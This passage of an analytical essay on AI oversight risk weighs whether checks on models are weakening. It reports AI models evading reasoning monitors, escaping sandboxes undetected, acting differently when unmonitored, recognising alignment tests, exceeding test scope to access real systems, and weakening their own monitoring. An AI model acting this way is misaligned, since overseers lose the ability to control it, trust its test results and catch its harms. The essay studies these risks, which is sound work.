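Most evidence for the feedback claim comes from laboratories. Hu and colleagues came closest to measuring a loop that increases a model's authority, in experiments where they had trained the first agents to cheat.

The evidence on checks is better. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Companies commonly have one model read another's actions and written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how this kind of oversight might weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*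 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties this oversight relies on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) summarises the tests. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. A monitor that relies on written reasoning has nothing to read in such cases. Newer models were also better at keeping a particular subject out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

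AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The newest model tested, code-named DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, so the rate has not risen steadily with newer models. Even so, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

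Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that escaping from a weak sandbox doesn't put a model in charge of anything. They distinguish a model's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do, and they argue that organisations can limit power even as capability grows. A bank that requires a second signature on a clerk's larger payments can require one on a model's too. Auditors, courts and regulators add pressure to keep such limits. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that a system will have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, so one that badly misreads its instructions should fail early.

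Ordinary institutions responded to the incidents of 2026. Chris Painter testified for METR at a U.S. Senate hearing on 30 September, less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, run before the attack, of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

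But these institutions need evidence, and companies control much of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential data and publish its overall conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because the details could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check and prove wrong.

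Early trials in less important work also screen models poorly, because 1,000 cases without a failure can't rule out a failure rate that would be intolerable in a more dangerous role. Until institutions can rely on checking how a model uses its authority, they could still keep models out of such roles by setting strict limits, as nuclear and aviation regulators do.

### Goals written in words

Even an unlikely failure becomes a serious possibility if a model stays in a role long enough. A 1% chance of a catastrophic action each year adds up to about 40% over fifty years, and a 0.1% chance adds up to about 5%. An aligned model could still share an error with its copies or come under an attacker's control.

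The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that misalignment is less likely in agents that use language models. The agents they discuss store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The agent's software gives these sentences to a language model, which works out what to do next. In one experiment they describe, a simulated resident of a small town woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading his neighbours to vote for him.

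Older systems learned their goals from a score, sometimes incorrectly. In a boat-racing game, one system earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Another learned to open chests in a setting with few keys, and when keys became plentiful it collected them for their own sake. A person can instead tell a language agent to try to win the race, and the language model already encodes the fact that circling in a lagoon won't win it. People can also read the agent's plan and stop the agent if they see something wrong.

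Agents in 2026 fit this description less well. Developers now train the language models themselves with reinforcement learning, so an agent has both a written goal and habits learned from scores. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini partly foresaw this when they wrote that companies would have a reason to invest in systems trained by reinforcement learning if those systems performed better.

They also doubted that a language model could secretly pursue its own goals through an agent, because nobody would tell the model that its output controlled one. Today's models do have that information, since they receive a list of tools with instructions for using them. The paper's other safeguard was that a model would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it. That still helps with plans lasting weeks, but a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without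 written working may not need to write down a short plan.

An agent may also go beyond the goal it receives. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic's public models have.

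In four other incidents, Claude received false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An agent that mistakes a real environment for a simulation can do real damage while pursuing a goal that would be harmless in a simulation.

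Written goals may help an attacker, who could take over an agent by changing a few sentences. A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's Alignment Forum post noted that Christiano, working on a related design, had worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed burdensome protections, and asked why the post had no similar discussion. In 2024 Yum argued that alignment could make people less safe overall, because a system that follows instructions is more useful to someone who wants to do harm. Kirk-Giannini shared many of these concerns but replied that the paper had claimed only to reduce the risk of people losing control. That is a fair defence of the paper, but the risk that an attacker could take over an agent remains.

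Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that readable reasoning is valuable. Investigators could explain why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face because many of the agents had written down their reasons, but this record didn't prevent the attack.

Many researchers have given a more general reason to expect misalignment, which is that a system with almost any goal would benefit from gaining power and avoiding shutdown. According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, finds some truth in this argument but thinks it vastly overstated to treat catastrophe as the default outcome. The fourth premise can survive his objection because it doesn't require a model to seek power. The failure could be a shared error, for example, which involves no motive.

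### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. The previous report rated it "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the rating for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also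 thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR describes this review as relatively lightweight, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

If the risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they improve unless safeguards and training improve too. In Baum's terms, METR's review supports a low T, the probability that a model can take over, but provides little evidence that K, the probability of catastrophe if it can, is also low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

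Anthropic's own argument depends heavily on its tests. The company considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe misalignment that a model shows across many situations. If a model did have such a fault, Anthropic thinks other measures would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026) had also warned, in its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, that this awareness might weaken the results of alignment tests. In December, UK AISI reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

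A model's output might mention that it could be in a test without its behavior changing as a result. But according to 凤凰网, AISI also found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests. If its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it suspects a test, the rule of three puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 0.3%. Now suppose it suspected a test in 960 of them and always behaved well when it did. Only the other 40 tests show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they can't rule out a failure rate of about 7% in that situation. That is a worst case, because the model may behave just as well when it isn't suspicious, but testers can't assume it does. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the companies' benchmarks.

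### Stopping in time

To withdraw a dangerous model before the harm is complete, people have to notice the danger, decide to act and carry out the decision. The decision becomes harder as dependence grows, because a more disruptive withdrawal needs stronger evidence to justify it.

Developers can take months to notice a problem. One of Claude's four break-ins happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August, when Anthropic was assembling records for METR. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained this case. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them and found no other cases as serious. The company also discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In October, OpenAI disclosed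 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

Yet developers and testers have repeatedly stopped or slowed work after finding a problem. OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models for eleven days in September. AISI halted its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the Mythos 5 incident. It resumed most of its evaluations about two months later, once it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety.

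The organisations lost time and money through those decisions, but no hospital or bank lost a service it relied on. The Pentagon did rely on Claude, and removing it took more than six months. The removal followed a dispute over terms of use, so we can also learn little from it about how fast people would act on evidence of danger. Six months might be fast enough to deal with a fault in an AI research agent if nobody had yet released the models it helped to build, but it would be far too slow to deal with a false missile warning.

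People can withdraw a model from only its riskiest uses, though. This is less disruptive than withdrawing it from everything at once, so weaker evidence can justify it. The option of partial withdrawal is the best reason to doubt the fifth premise, but it works only if people know which uses are the riskiest and have kept a fallback for them. It may also come too late if the model has already caused irreversible harm.

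### Multiplying the premises

If each of the five premises has a 50% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that they are all true is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

This is a useful warning against long stories in which every step sounds plausible. But the result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates, rising from 1% if each premise gets 40% to 8% if each gets 60%. Splitting each premise in two and giving all ten parts 50% would lower the result to 0.1% without any new evidence.

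The premises aren't independent either. Suppose governments and companies are equally likely to be careful or careless, and each premise has a 10% chance of being true if they are careful and a 90% chance if they are careless. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 30%, compared with about 3% if they were independent, because carelessness makes all of them more likely.

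It is safer to estimate each premise's probability assuming the earlier ones are true. In this example, the estimates would be 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, and their product is about 30%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in 2021 for a related argument about power-seeking AI systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini took four of Carlsmith's premises, assumed that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), and recalculated the result for language agents in two ways.

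| Premise | Carlsmith | Smaller reductions | Larger reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Some systems meet conditions that make them seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents make two of the premises "very substantially" less likely and one "moderately" less likely. The last two columns both follow this argument and differ only in the numbers they assign to those words. "Very substantially" means a reduction of a half in one column and nine tenths in the other. These different numbers change the final answer 38-fold. A calculation like this can help people find where they disagree, but its result is no more reliable than the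 guesses it uses.

The total risk may also be higher than the estimate for any one route. If four independent routes each had a 3% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be about 11%. Competition could be one such route, even without feedback between models.

### Competition without feedback

Suppose an accounts office can save £40,000 a year by dropping its checks on the invoice agent. The saving gives it a reason to drop them regardless of what other offices do or what the agent has done before. If thousands of offices drop their checks for the same reason, models gain authority over a great deal of money without any feedback loop.

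This process stops when there are no more savings to make. Feedback is necessary to the argument only if that happens before a model reaches a role in which it could cause a catastrophe. In military targeting, demand for speed may be enough to put a model in such a role. The Pentagon expanded its use of Maven while cutting the staff who checked for risks to civilians, and nothing in the public record suggests that models influencing one another played any part in those decisions.

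*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) makes a similar argument about developers, saying that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a related exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed choices that had cost the company money, including strong safeguards against biological misuse, and argued that a responsible company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry.

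The exchange doesn't settle whether competition caused the change. The pauses and slower training in 2026 show that companies sometimes accept a delay for safety, but the companies returned to the race afterwards. The ordinary institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could reduce the competitive pressure by imposing the same limits on every company, so that a careful one wouldn't lose customers to the rest.

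Feedback would make the problem harder to control. A regulator can find and forbid a manager's decision to drop an office's checks to save money, but there may be no such decision when agents pick up bad habits from one another or one agent starts assigning work to the others.

### Which premise matters most

Halving the probability of any premise halves the product, so the product can't show which premise matters most. The premises differ in what would remain of the argument without them. Competition could still put a model in a dangerous role if feedback turned out to be weak, and an army could let a model choose its targets even if society never came to depend on models.

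Defeating every version of the argument would require proof that no model would ever act catastrophically. That proof would have to rule out misalignment, shared errors and capture by an attacker, and METR's review found the evidence inadequate to confidently rule out even misalignment.

The claim that authority will grow faster than checks is more likely to turn out false, and the argument would be much weaker without it. With reliable checks, people could keep a model out of roles it wasn't safe enough for, catch more of its errors, and have evidence to justify withdrawing it early. Society could then depend on models much as it depends on electricity, which is also dangerous but has faults that engineers know how to detect and contain. But AISI's results suggest that checks on the most capable models are currently getting weaker. Better checks would help least where harm takes only minutes,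 as when a model advises a president during a missile warning, and keeping the model out of such roles is safer.
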